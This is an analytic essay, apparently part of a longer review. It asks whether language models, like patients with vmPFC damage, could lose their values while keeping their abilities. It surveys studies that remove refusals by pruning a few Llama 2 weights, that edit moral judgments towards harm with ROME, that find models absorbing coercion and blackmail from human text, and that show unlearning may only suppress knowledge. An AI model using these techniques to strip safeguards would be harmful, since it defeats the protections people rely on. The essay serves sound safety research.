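A patient like EVR and a language model have almost nothing physical in common, so findings about one don't automatically apply to the other. An argument that connects them could run as follows:

1. People learn at least some of their values.
2. These values guide conduct through parts of the brain that a person can lose without losing much intelligence.
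3. The reason is something general about systems that learn, not a peculiarity of human anatomy.
4. Large language models share this general feature.
5. Therefore, a model could lose its values and keep its abilities.

The argument in this section is a reconstruction, because no one seems to have published all of it, though parts are familiar. *Alignment as Neural Integration*, a forum essay, starts from patients with vmPFC damage who reason well but decide badly, and draws lessons for AI. *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) also discusses such patients. Both use brain research to consider what AI systems should be given, while the argument here is about what AI systems could lose.

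Its conclusion is that a model's values are separable from its abilities, not that they are fragile.

### What people learn and what they can lose

People clearly learn some of their values, since children raised in different places grow up with different ideas of what is polite or fair. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain algorithms, proposes that over 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch. He thinks the rest, including the brainstem, does not, and that it supplies the rewards that teach the learning part what to pursue. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this division and says it should help with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values people intend.

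Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, also treats values as learned. In this theory, experience builds up many "shards", each influencing behaviour in the kind of situation that produced it. Someone's honesty at work and kindness to friends might then be separate shards, and damage could remove one without the other. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, objects that the theory neglects top-down influences in the brain, which may make the learning of values less local than the theory implies.

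The claim about what people can lose holds only in a narrow form. Brain damage can weaken concern for others while scores on well-defined tests stay normal, but many patients also struggle with open-ended problems. The lesions are scattered over several regions, which doesn't affect the claim because values can be separable without being in one place.

### Would any learning system keep values and intelligence apart?

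The best evidence that learning alone can produce specialized parts comes from language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six models 46 tasks in four domains thought to depend on different brain networks in people. Each task used pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. For example, one pair was about how Ali feels after a competition, which Ali won in one question and lost in the other.

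The researchers compared a model's activity on the two versions to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the answer. They then took the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons for one task, replaced their activity with activity from the other version of the question, and measured the effect on the remaining tasks.

| Domain of the neurons | Loss of accuracy in the same domain | Loss of accuracy in other domains |
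|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning, such as arithmetic and code | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-2, an older model that failed the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer divisions come from being able to solve the problems, not just from differences in wording between domains.

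Han and colleagues suggest that specialization prevents interference. If the same neurons handled arithmetic and other people's feelings, each adjustment that improved the arithmetic might make the model worse at understanding feelings. Brains would face the same problem, so preventing interference could be the general feature that the argument depends on. Some neuroscientists think the brain has specialized areas because they save energy, but that can't explain the result in these models, because their training did not penalize them for using more neurons.

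But the models are not fully independent of the human case, because they learned from text that people wrote, which may reflect how human minds divide up their work. Different abilities also don't always rely on separate mechanisms. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence that models use shared mechanisms for working out what people believe and what they mean by a remark.

A bigger problem is that Han and colleagues tested abilities, not values. Only two of their nine social tasks involved judging norms, and EVR would probably have done well on all nine. Interfering with the social neurons makes a model worse at identifying how Ali feels, which is different from making it indifferent to Ali. The study shows that a learned system can separate several kinds of reasoning from one another, but not that it separates reasoning from whatever leads it to treat people well.

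Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* gives a more abstract reason to expect that aims and knowledge are separable. Someone who watches a man queue for ice cream learns what the queue is for and what the man wants, but has no reason to join it unless they already want ice cream. Similarly, a person can understand what others feel without caring about it. If knowledge doesn't create aims, any system that has both could in principle lose its aims and keep its knowledge. However, two things can be logically independent and still share the same machinery, so damage to that machinery can harm both, as a scratch on a record damages both the words and the tune of a song.

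The main alternative explanation is anatomical. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that evolution made people less ruthless by giving them social instincts (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). If these instincts have their own circuits deep in the brain, vmPFC damage might break the connection between the instincts and the person's moral knowledge while leaving both intact. The dissociation would then depend on built-in instincts, and a system without them would have no such connection to break.

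We can't tell from studies of patients which of these explanations is right, because all the patients have the same basic anatomy. The dissociation could plausibly come from something general about learning, but this remains the least supported step in the argument.

### How language models acquire their conduct

Byrnes calls how language models learn "profoundly disanalogous" to how brains learn. During pretraining, a model that learns to predict the next word in a text also learns to produce that word, whereas a person can predict what someone else will say without saying it. People imitate others when they want to, but a pretrained model imitates human text without any such motive.

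Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Byrnes thinks this mostly selects among patterns the model already has. He illustrates the point with partly invented figures for the chance that a model solves a difficult mathematical problem:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
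| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After training on problems with checkable answers | 30% |

In this example, pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, while all later training multiplies it by only 300. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay objects that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so it may have more influence than Byrnes assumes.

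If Byrnes is right, a well-behaved model still contains the patterns of bad conduct it learned from human text. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) similarly argue that training on human feedback makes coercive strategies less prominent without eliminating them. They call it a "category error" to treat a model's threats or blackmail as a pathology, because people often use coercion when they have power over someone, and the model has learned from records of them doing so.

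This supports the argument's conclusion, but for a different reason. EVR lost brain tissue, whereas a model that turns callous after a little further training may have lost nothing, if the training only made a different learned pattern dominant. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) found that training on as few as 36 questionnaire items could shift models towards human antisocial traits, and they interpret their results in this way.

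Imitation might also make values harder to separate from abilities. Byrnes thinks models pick up human-like desires along with human-like behaviour, because the desires underlie the behaviour. A model that learned medicine from doctors who cared about their patients might store some of its medical knowledge together with its concern for patients.

The comparison with brains may fit a different kind of AI better. Byrnes expects future "brain-like" systems to get their behaviour from reinforcement learning instead of imitation, and their aims from a reward function their programmers write. Knowledge and motivation would then have different sources, as he believes they do in people. But such a system would have no concern for others to lose unless its programmers found a way to build it in. Byrnes is interested in certain personality disorders partly because they might reveal what normally makes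 people kind to friends and family, and whether something similar would work in an AI. The commenter suggests, more hopefully, that systems built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as they become more capable.

### Does a model have values to lose?

The argument from brain injury to AI systems fails if models have no values. *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (Nerantzi, 2025) examines the popular comparison between AI systems and psychopaths and finds that both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, but can choose effective means to their ends. The causes differ because psychopaths are conscious people with an emotional deficit, while there is insufficient evidence that AI systems feel anything. On this view, models start out without the moral emotions that vmPFC damage takes away.

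Damasio and his colleagues (Christov-Moore, Reggente et al., 2023) similarly argue that giving machines only the ability to recognize and perform emotions promotes sociopathic behaviour. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* reports Damasio's proposal to give a machine internal variables that represent its own health, which it would try to keep in balance. To be empathic, Damasio says, the machine must also act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

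The argument doesn't require feelings, though, if having a value just means being disposed to act in certain ways. The disposition would need to be more than a verbal habit, such as refusing to help a poisoner only when the request contains the word "poison". A model has something more like a value if it also refuses when the poisoner asks for an undetectable ingredient for a neighbour's tea, and still refuses when offered a reward. Whatever in the weights produces these refusals is part of the model's value implementation, and training could change it whether or not the model feels anything.

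This interpretation supports a weaker conclusion, that a model could lose its reliable good conduct but keep its abilities. That still matters for safety, because a person whom the model helps to poison is harmed whichever interpretation is correct.

### How a model differs from a patient

A stroke destroys tissue regardless of its function. Fine-tuning adjusts many weights at once to improve the model's score on chosen examples. It can therefore teach new behavior, which a stroke can't do, and it can leave most of the machinery for reasoning intact. The closest human counterpart to fine-tuning may be joining a violent gang. Lesion studies are a better guide to the effects of ablation on a model than to the effects of fine-tuning.

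This difference makes the conclusion more likely but weakens the evidence for it. Training aimed at a model's conduct could well change that conduct with less disturbance to the model than random damage would cause in changing it. But we can't tell from the patients how much less, because nobody has retrained a brain by adjusting its connections one by one.

People also keep learning after an injury. They may find new ways to cope, or they may lose friends and the chance to practise treating people well. A typical language model's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it again, so it doesn't recover or decline by itself, although text in a conversation can change how it acts. Byrnes expects future systems to keep learning without supervision. If they do, their values might also drift after release.

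Developers can also compare a changed model with an intact copy and restore the original, which no one could do for Gage or EVR. They can examine every neuron and connection in the model, which Han and colleagues see as a major advantage over studying brains. This makes a loss of values much easier to detect and undo, if someone looks for it and controls every copy. If a model's weights are public, anyone can alter a copy, and the developer can't restore that copy.

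### Yudkowsky's sense of "fragile"

Writers on AI risk often use "fragile" in a different sense. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition, which might find one excellent experience and replay it forever.

Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with errors in what a system values, not with how easily damage changes those values. *Complexity of value* explains his related idea that an AI would need a large amount of information to do the right thing without further human guidance. Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead to importantly different results when a system optimizes for them to an extreme degree.

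A system can be fragile in either sense without the other. A phone number with one wrong digit will reach a stranger even if it is carved in stone. Evidence from brain injury concerns only how easily values are damaged, so it can't show whether a small error in an AI's values would ruin the future.

Near the end of his essay, Yudkowsky briefly discusses physical damage, warning that the "physical representation" of human values could shatter and never return, because nothing would be left that wanted to restore it. The outcome was less drastic for patients with vmPFC damage. They still did some work to benefit a stranger, and other people still wanted to help them recover. Developers could likewise restore a damaged model from a copy, as long as they remained in control.

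### Four predictions for models

Researchers can experiment on models directly, so the analogy with injured brains is more useful as a source of predictions than as proof. A failed prediction would weaken the analogy, but the conclusion could still be true, because a model might lose its good conduct in a way that no brain does.

1. Small parts of a model matter greatly for conduct and little for ability. In the Iowa registry, social disturbance had no significant correlation with IQ. A fair test would use ability tests as demanding as the tests of conduct, and would look for other parts whose loss has the opposite effect. The prediction fails if every change that ends good conduct does similar damage to reasoning.

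2. Knowledge of norms outlasts conduct. EVR could explain duties much better than he could fulfil his own. An altered model should still say that cheating customers is wrong, but cheat them when it has a shop to run. The prediction fails if its moral judgments get worse before its conduct does, or at the same rate.

3. The effect of an intervention depends on the stage of training. People injured as small children often had poorer moral knowledge than those injured as adults. Similarly, interfering with what a model learns about norms early in pretraining should impair its understanding more than the same interference after it has learned them. Han and colleagues leave open whether artificial systems have sensitive periods like those in brain development. Early training need not affect everything, however. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about AI systems behaving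 well had a fairly narrow effect on models' general personality. The prediction fails if the same intervention has the same effect whenever it happens.

4. The place where damage shows need not be the place where a change works best. Cutting the optic nerve blinds an eye, but nobody could teach a person to recognize faces by operating on the nerve. A part of a model whose removal ends good conduct might likewise only carry information from elsewhere. Researchers could rank a model's parts by how much removing each one changes its conduct, then by how well editing each one produces a chosen change. The prediction fails if the two rankings largely agree.

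## Locating and editing what governs a language model's conduct

Most research on whether a model's good conduct depends on small parts of the model has studied refusals of harmful requests, because refusals are easy to count. Evidence on whether such parts are also the best places to make changes comes mainly from edits to models' factual knowledge.

### The weights that refusals depend on

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, which Meta had trained extensively to refuse harmful requests. They found that about 3 per cent of the weights mattered a great deal for refusals but little for ordinary tasks. When they removed these weights, the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose from zero to over 90 per cent.

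The result for ranks was similar. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. Wei and colleagues call each pattern a "rank". Fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5 per cent, were critical for refusals.

The damaged models kept most of their ability, but not always all of it. The smaller model originally averaged 0.58 on six tests of reading and reasoning, and Wei and colleagues counted its ability as preserved if it stayed above 0.50. Guessing would score about 0.38, because three of the tests offer two answers and three offer four, so a drop to 0.50 would be a real loss. In the clearest case, the model still scored 0.58 with one small set of ranks removed, but it complied with 71 per cent of harmful requests in ordinary use.

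The measure of harm was also generous. Any answer without a typical refusal phrase counted as compliance, even if it was garbled or useless.

The 3 per cent leaves out weights that ordinary tasks also need. When the researchers removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, including those shared with ordinary tasks, accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. This makes sense, because a model can't sensibly refuse to help with a fraud unless it understands the request, recognizes that fraud is illegal and can write a reply.

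### Is there a single safety region?

Later work on other models mostly supports the finding that refusals depend on a small part of the network. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) summarises several studies as finding that refusals rely on less than 1 per cent of the weights. But different searches do not find the same weights, which suggests that refusals have no fixed location.

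Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods of finding a "safety region" in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and other models. They ran each method with ten different sets of harmful requests, then measured the overlap by dividing the number of weights that all ten searches found by the number that at least one found. For example, two searches that each found 100 weights and shared 60 would have an overlap of 60 divided by 140, or 0.43.

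| What the search ranked | Overlap of the ten regions | Overlap without weights that ordinary tasks need |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, by their effect on the model's error | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Weights, by their effect on a layer's output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |

The remaining two methods did worse. One looked at weights that fine-tuning adds to a model, and its overlap in a Mistral model was only 0.01. The other looked for whole layers, and Li and colleagues could not reproduce its published results.

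They conclude that a well-defined safety region may not exist, or that current methods can't find it reliably. Most of these overlaps are still far above chance, since ten random samples of 1 per cent of the weights would share almost none. But a disproportionate share of the weights that every search found are also needed for ordinary tasks, so removing the weights those tasks need lowered the overlap.

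These results don't contradict those of Wei and colleagues, because a model may have many small sets of weights whose loss would end its refusals.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They compared five Llama and Qwen models before and after safety training and identified the main directions in which the weights had moved. They then trained the models further, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. This made both the mathematics training and the harmful training more effective than keeping the part along random directions. When they instead removed the part along the safety-training directions, the models became less harmful but also lost mathematical skill.

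This is good evidence that the main directions of safety training are ones in which the model learns easily, whatever it is learning. It is weaker evidence about whether a small set of weights supports the refusals a model already makes. Those weights could lie outside the main directions, and Ponkshe and colleagues looked only for patterns that simple linear methods can separate.

Training can also make refusals less localized. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained four models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families to refuse. During training, they gradually silenced the neurons each model's refusals had depended on, then switched those neurons back on afterward.

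They scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific and convincing one. They then attacked the models by removing small sets of neurons, and counted only the highest-scoring of five answers to each request.

| Model | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.81 | 0.11 |
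| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 0.79 | 0.13 |

Each attack began with a new search of the retrained model, so the protection didn't depend on the attacker targeting the old neurons. General ability changed little. On two common-sense tests, the larger Llama model gained two to three points and Gemma lost about two. The retrained models also resisted persuasion and role play better, although their training examples included neither. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test whether the models would keep refusing after someone deliberately trained them on harmful answers.

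The prediction about conduct and ability therefore holds for refusals, with two reservations. The ability tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, which are easier than the open-ended problems that vmPFC patients struggled with. A double dissociation would also require parts whose loss harms reasoning but not refusals, and the main experiments did not test for them. Ordinary training seems to concentrate refusals in a few weights because it does not encourage a backup, so the same may not be true of learning systems in general.

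### Refusing a request and recognizing harm

Losing the ability to refuse does not necessarily mean losing a value. A receptionist may care a great deal about who gets in but be too timid to turn anyone away. Another may turn away visitors without an appointment and not care who gets in.

Some refusals are clearly narrow habits. Safety-trained models sometimes decline harmless questions because of a single word, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. The four models that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko studied refused 2 to 5 per cent of such questions before retraining.

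Models also represent harm separately from the decision to refuse. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across that list. Researchers often find one by averaging the activations for two kinds of text, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracting one average from the other. Steering means adding this pattern to the activations.

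In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without reversing its judgment of how harmful the instruction was. When the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal judgment of harmfulness barely changed. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the two directions are separable, and describes a training method that links them more closely.

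This fits the prediction that knowledge of norms outlasts good conduct, as it did in EVR. But a model that detects harm may only be classifying text, as a spam filter does. EVR had cared about his work and family before his operation, whereas the harmfulness direction doesn't show that a model ever cared about the people a request might hurt.

Researchers could better test whether refusal is part of something broader by damaging a model's refusals and then checking whether it also cheats customers, lies to its user or ignores a bystander's safety. In the retraining experiment, models whose refusals had become sturdier also did better on a test of truthfulness. This is weak evidence of a link, but the extra training might have improved both for different reasons.

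### Directions and neurons for moral values

Other researchers have looked for parts of a model that correspond to values more directly. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They calculated a direction for each concern from short descriptions of people doing wrong. They then ran the models on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, and the directions separated the posts in ways that matched the labels.

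The directions were already present after pretraining, and later training altered them selectively. Steering along them shifted the models' moral answers, so they affect what a model writes. Yu and colleagues describe the models' moral concepts as "distributed, layered, and partly disentangled", which fits poorly with the idea of a moral centre.

Removing such a direction has had mixed effects. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that removing the direction for one moral concern from the language model OLMo 2 damaged its writing about that concern more than its writing about the others. The gap grew from 0.12 in an early layer to 0.32 in a later one. But the experiment included no comparison with random directions, so removing any stable direction might have had a similar effect.

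*Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that removing a morality direction did not reliably change a model's moral ratings, so the researchers had to reverse the direction instead. They suggest that morality might be "more redundantly or strongly represented", though they were not sure why removal had failed.

Deletion may also be the wrong test for some values. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) describes a search for neurons linked to four dimensions from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, such as openness to change. Each value has two opposite aspects, and switching a neuron off doesn't determine which one the model expresses, so the researchers changed how active the neurons were instead. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) finds that a model uses only partly shared mechanisms to express its own values and those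 a prompt tells it to adopt. A neuron that changes how a model plays a generous character might therefore have no effect on the model's own generosity.

These studies cover more of morality than studies of refusal do, but they mostly measure what a model writes about moral questions. J.S. condemned offences but still attacked people, so changing a model's moral ratings may not change how it treats people.

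### How ROME changes a fact

Model editing aims to replace one piece of what a model has learned and leave the rest alone. The best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing), comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact, using a technique called causal tracing. It involves running the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

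1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model usually no longer predicts "Seattle".
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back the recorded activations at one layer and one position in the text.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.92 in the clean run, 0.00 in the corrupted run and 0.40 in the restoration run. Then the restored activations carry a good deal of information about the fact.

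Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single place recovered up to 8.7 of those. The most important places before the end of the prompt were in the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name. Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each position in the text separately, and little came from the attention heads.

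ROME changes one matrix in such a layer. It treats the matrix as a memory that receives a key and returns a value. To make the matrix return a new value for a chosen key, it applies the formula

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

- **W** is the matrix before the edit, and **W′** is the matrix after it.
- **k** is the key, the column of numbers that the matrix receives when the model reads the subject's name. Meng and colleagues average it over several texts that end with the name.
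- **v** is the value, the output that makes the model give the new answer. A computer search finds it, while trying to preserve the model's general idea of what the subject is.
- **C** is a matrix that records which keys are common in ordinary text, and **C⁻¹** is its inverse. It reduces the edit's effect on common keys.
- **ᵀ** turns a column of numbers into a row.
- **Λ** is a column of numbers. It is the gap between the desired output v and the current output Wk, scaled so that the edit closes the gap exactly.

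In this invented example, each key and value has only two numbers. Let C be the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged, so C⁻¹k = k. Let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let k be (1, 1). Multiplying each row of W by k, number by number, and adding the results gives Wk = (2, 1). Suppose the new fact requires v = (4, 3).

The gap v − Wk is then (2, 2). The denominator kᵀk is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, so Λ is (1, 1). Multiplying the column Λ by the row (1, 1) gives a matrix whose rows are both (1, 1). Adding this matrix to W gives W′, whose rows are (3, 1) and (1, 2).

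| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited subject | (2, 1) | (4, 3) |
| (1, −1), an unrelated subject | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (1, 0), a similar subject | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |

The edit produces exactly the required output for the edited subject's key. It also changes the output for similar keys, but not for keys at right angles to the edited one.

The method is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is a single column times a single row. This structure leaves a trace in the weights, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses that trace to identify the edited layer.

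Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts into GPT-2 XL. After each edit, the model almost always gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4 per cent of reworded prompts. For similar subjects, whose facts should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same false facts, it did so 40.4 per cent of the time.

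In one example, they changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model then described Curie as a physician and credited him with the first vaccine, but still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before. But the edits work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in another city may still name it when someone asks for a landmark in Seattle. Human readers also found the writing of a model edited this way somewhat less fluent than that of a model edited by a restricted form of fine-tuning.

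### Where a fact is and where an edit works

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. On average, edits worked best in the layers where tracing found the strongest effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this pattern held for individual facts.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested whether causal tracing, which estimates where a model stores a fact, shows where to edit that fact. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already completed correctly. For each fact, it compared the strength of the tracing effect at a layer with how well ROME, an editing method, could change the fact there. If tracing showed where to edit, ROME should have worked better on facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the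 correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and a related method usually edit, yet editing the usual layers still changed them.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

This result is partly explained by ROME's success rate, which was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last and so left little variation for tracing to predict. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments the layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5 per cent on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 per cent.

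Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. Information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit at one layer may override what others contribute. The researchers still consider tracing informative about where a model carries a fact, and it helped reveal the importance of the last piece of the subject's name, but it doesn't show where to intervene.

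So the prediction that the best site for damage can differ from the best site for repair holds for facts, at least in the two older models tested. The match that Meng and colleagues saw is compatible with this, because middle layers can be the best place to edit in general even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help to choose among layers.

For conduct, the nearest evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who froze up to two thirds of a Llama 2 model's weights, starting with those most important for refusals, and then trained the model briefly on harmless examples. With 100 examples, refusals weakened almost as much as they did with no weights frozen. They suspect the training created new routes around the frozen weights. A part can therefore be necessary for a model's present conduct without being the only place where training can change that conduct. None of these studies directly compared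 the best places to remove with the best places to edit for the same conduct.

### Editing moral judgments

Methods for editing facts change which word a model associates with a subject. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tested whether these methods can also change moral judgments, using about 1,200 edits based on four ethical theories. One edit changed the model's judgment of what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". Ripa and Davies then reworded either the verb or the action and checked whether GPT-2 XL still gave the new judgment.

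| Method | Edited sentence | Reworded verb | Reworded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 79% | 27% |
| LoRA | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63% | 18% | 16% |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. It did much better than ROME, so Ripa and Davies suggest that moral reasoning may be more distributed across a model than facts are.

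The table is weak evidence for this. ROME uses the wording of the action as its key, so rewording "cheating on an exam" as "bending the rules during an exam" gives the matrix a different key. Meng and colleagues kept the subject's name the same in their reworded prompts, so their 96.4 per cent should be compared with the 79 per cent for reworded verbs, and only roughly, because the two studies counted success differently. Ripa and Davies also edited a default layer without checking whether another would work better.

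The edits are also narrow because they change how a model describes an act, and a person who starts calling cheating "creative" might still never cheat. Huang, Tan and colleagues came closer to conduct in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) by asking models what they would do. In one scenario, a student discusses a group project and can either credit the others or play down their work. The researchers edited models towards the kinder or the more harmful choice, and both ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning usually succeeded.

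A single edit also changed how models answered other moral questions. Edits towards harm could lower a model's accuracy across many scenarios, and edits towards kindness could raise it. Judgments about justice and virtue shifted most easily, while judgments about duties were more resistant. If changing the answer to one question about a group project also changes answers to unrelated dilemmas, the edit has probably altered something more general than a single association. A similar effect after narrow fine-tuning is called emergent misalignment.

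At least some of the change could have occurred without any change in the model's values. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so an edit that made a model favour one of them would shift its score. Ripa and Davies, by contrast, found almost no effect on neighbouring judgments, but they measured changes in the probability of particular words and acknowledge that their test was limited. Neither study gave an edited model a real task in which it could help or hurt someone, so "conduct" here means a stated choice.

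### Side effects and repeated edits

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the moral edits harmed other abilities in Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights. These are its percentage scores before and after edits with ROME.

| Test | Before | After an edit towards harm | After an edit towards kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 62.2 | 61.8 | 61.0 |
| General knowledge | 33.0 | 33.5 | 33.1 |
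| Arithmetic word problems | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.5 |

The scores hardly moved, which fits the idea that a model's moral answers are separable from its abilities, but two of the four tests are less convincing than the others. A score of 62 per cent on yes-or-no questions is not far above guessing, so that test could not have shown much of a loss. The arithmetic score is surprisingly high for such a small model, and the scoring may have been too lenient to detect damage.

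Several edits in a row are riskier than one because a later edit can partly undo an earlier one. In the two-number example, the first edit changed the output for the similar key (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (3, 1). Suppose a second edit restores (2, 0). The formula then gives a matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 2). With this matrix, the output for the first subject is (3, 2) instead of (4, 3), so the second edit has undone half of the first edit's change.

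Real keys contain thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room for edits that don't interfere, and C protects common keys. Even so, each edit slightly changes the output for any key similar to its target, and these changes can add up. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to edit one fact at a time, as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. They later developed a different method for making many edits at once.

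Moral edits are more vulnerable to this problem than factual ones. The Space Needle has one location, but honesty applies to exams, receipts, medical records and many other things, whose keys may be only partly similar. Making a model honest one situation at a time would require many edits, and later edits could disturb earlier ones.

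## Unlearning: whether training removes knowledge or only its use

Although EVR's moral knowledge no longer guided much of what he did, examiners could find out what he knew by asking him. A language model can also keep knowledge that no longer affects its behavior, but asking is not a reliable test if its developers have trained it not to show that knowledge.

Unlearning is training or editing meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or abilities while keeping everything else. Researchers usually supply examples of what to forget (the "forget set") and what to keep (the "retain set"). Choosing the forget set can be hard. For example, someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song may not know which training documents quote it. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that this choice determines both what a model can unlearn and what else gets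 damaged.

### What an unlearning objective does to the weights

A common method, gradient difference, adjusts the weights to minimize

L = −L_forget + α × L_retain.

L_forget and L_retain are the model's prediction errors on the two sets, and α controls how much the retain set counts. The error on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Because of the minus sign, minimizing L raises the error on the forget set. Without the retain term, the method is called gradient ascent.

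Suppose that a small increase in one weight raises the forget error by 2 units and leaves the retain error unchanged, while the same increase in a second weight raises both errors by 1 unit. Gradient ascent on the forget error alone raises both weights, so the model also gets worse on the retain text. With the retain term and α = 1, the two effects on the second weight cancel out, and only the first weight changes. The retain term therefore directs the change towards weights that the model doesn't need for other text.

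Any change that raises the forget error satisfies this formula, including one that leaves the knowledge in place but keeps it from reaching the output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), another widely used method, pushes the model's activations in a random direction when the model reads text from the forget set. Some methods don't change the weights. *K-Bench* (2026) describes several that alter the input or the activations while the model runs, and notes that these may hide knowledge without affecting how the model represents it.

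### How to tell removal from suppression

One way to test whether a model still has the information is to use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an answer from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is still there, but it may also be there when the probe fails, in a form the probe can't detect. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes do badly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method, even though cleverly worded prompts can still extract the supposedly lost knowledge.

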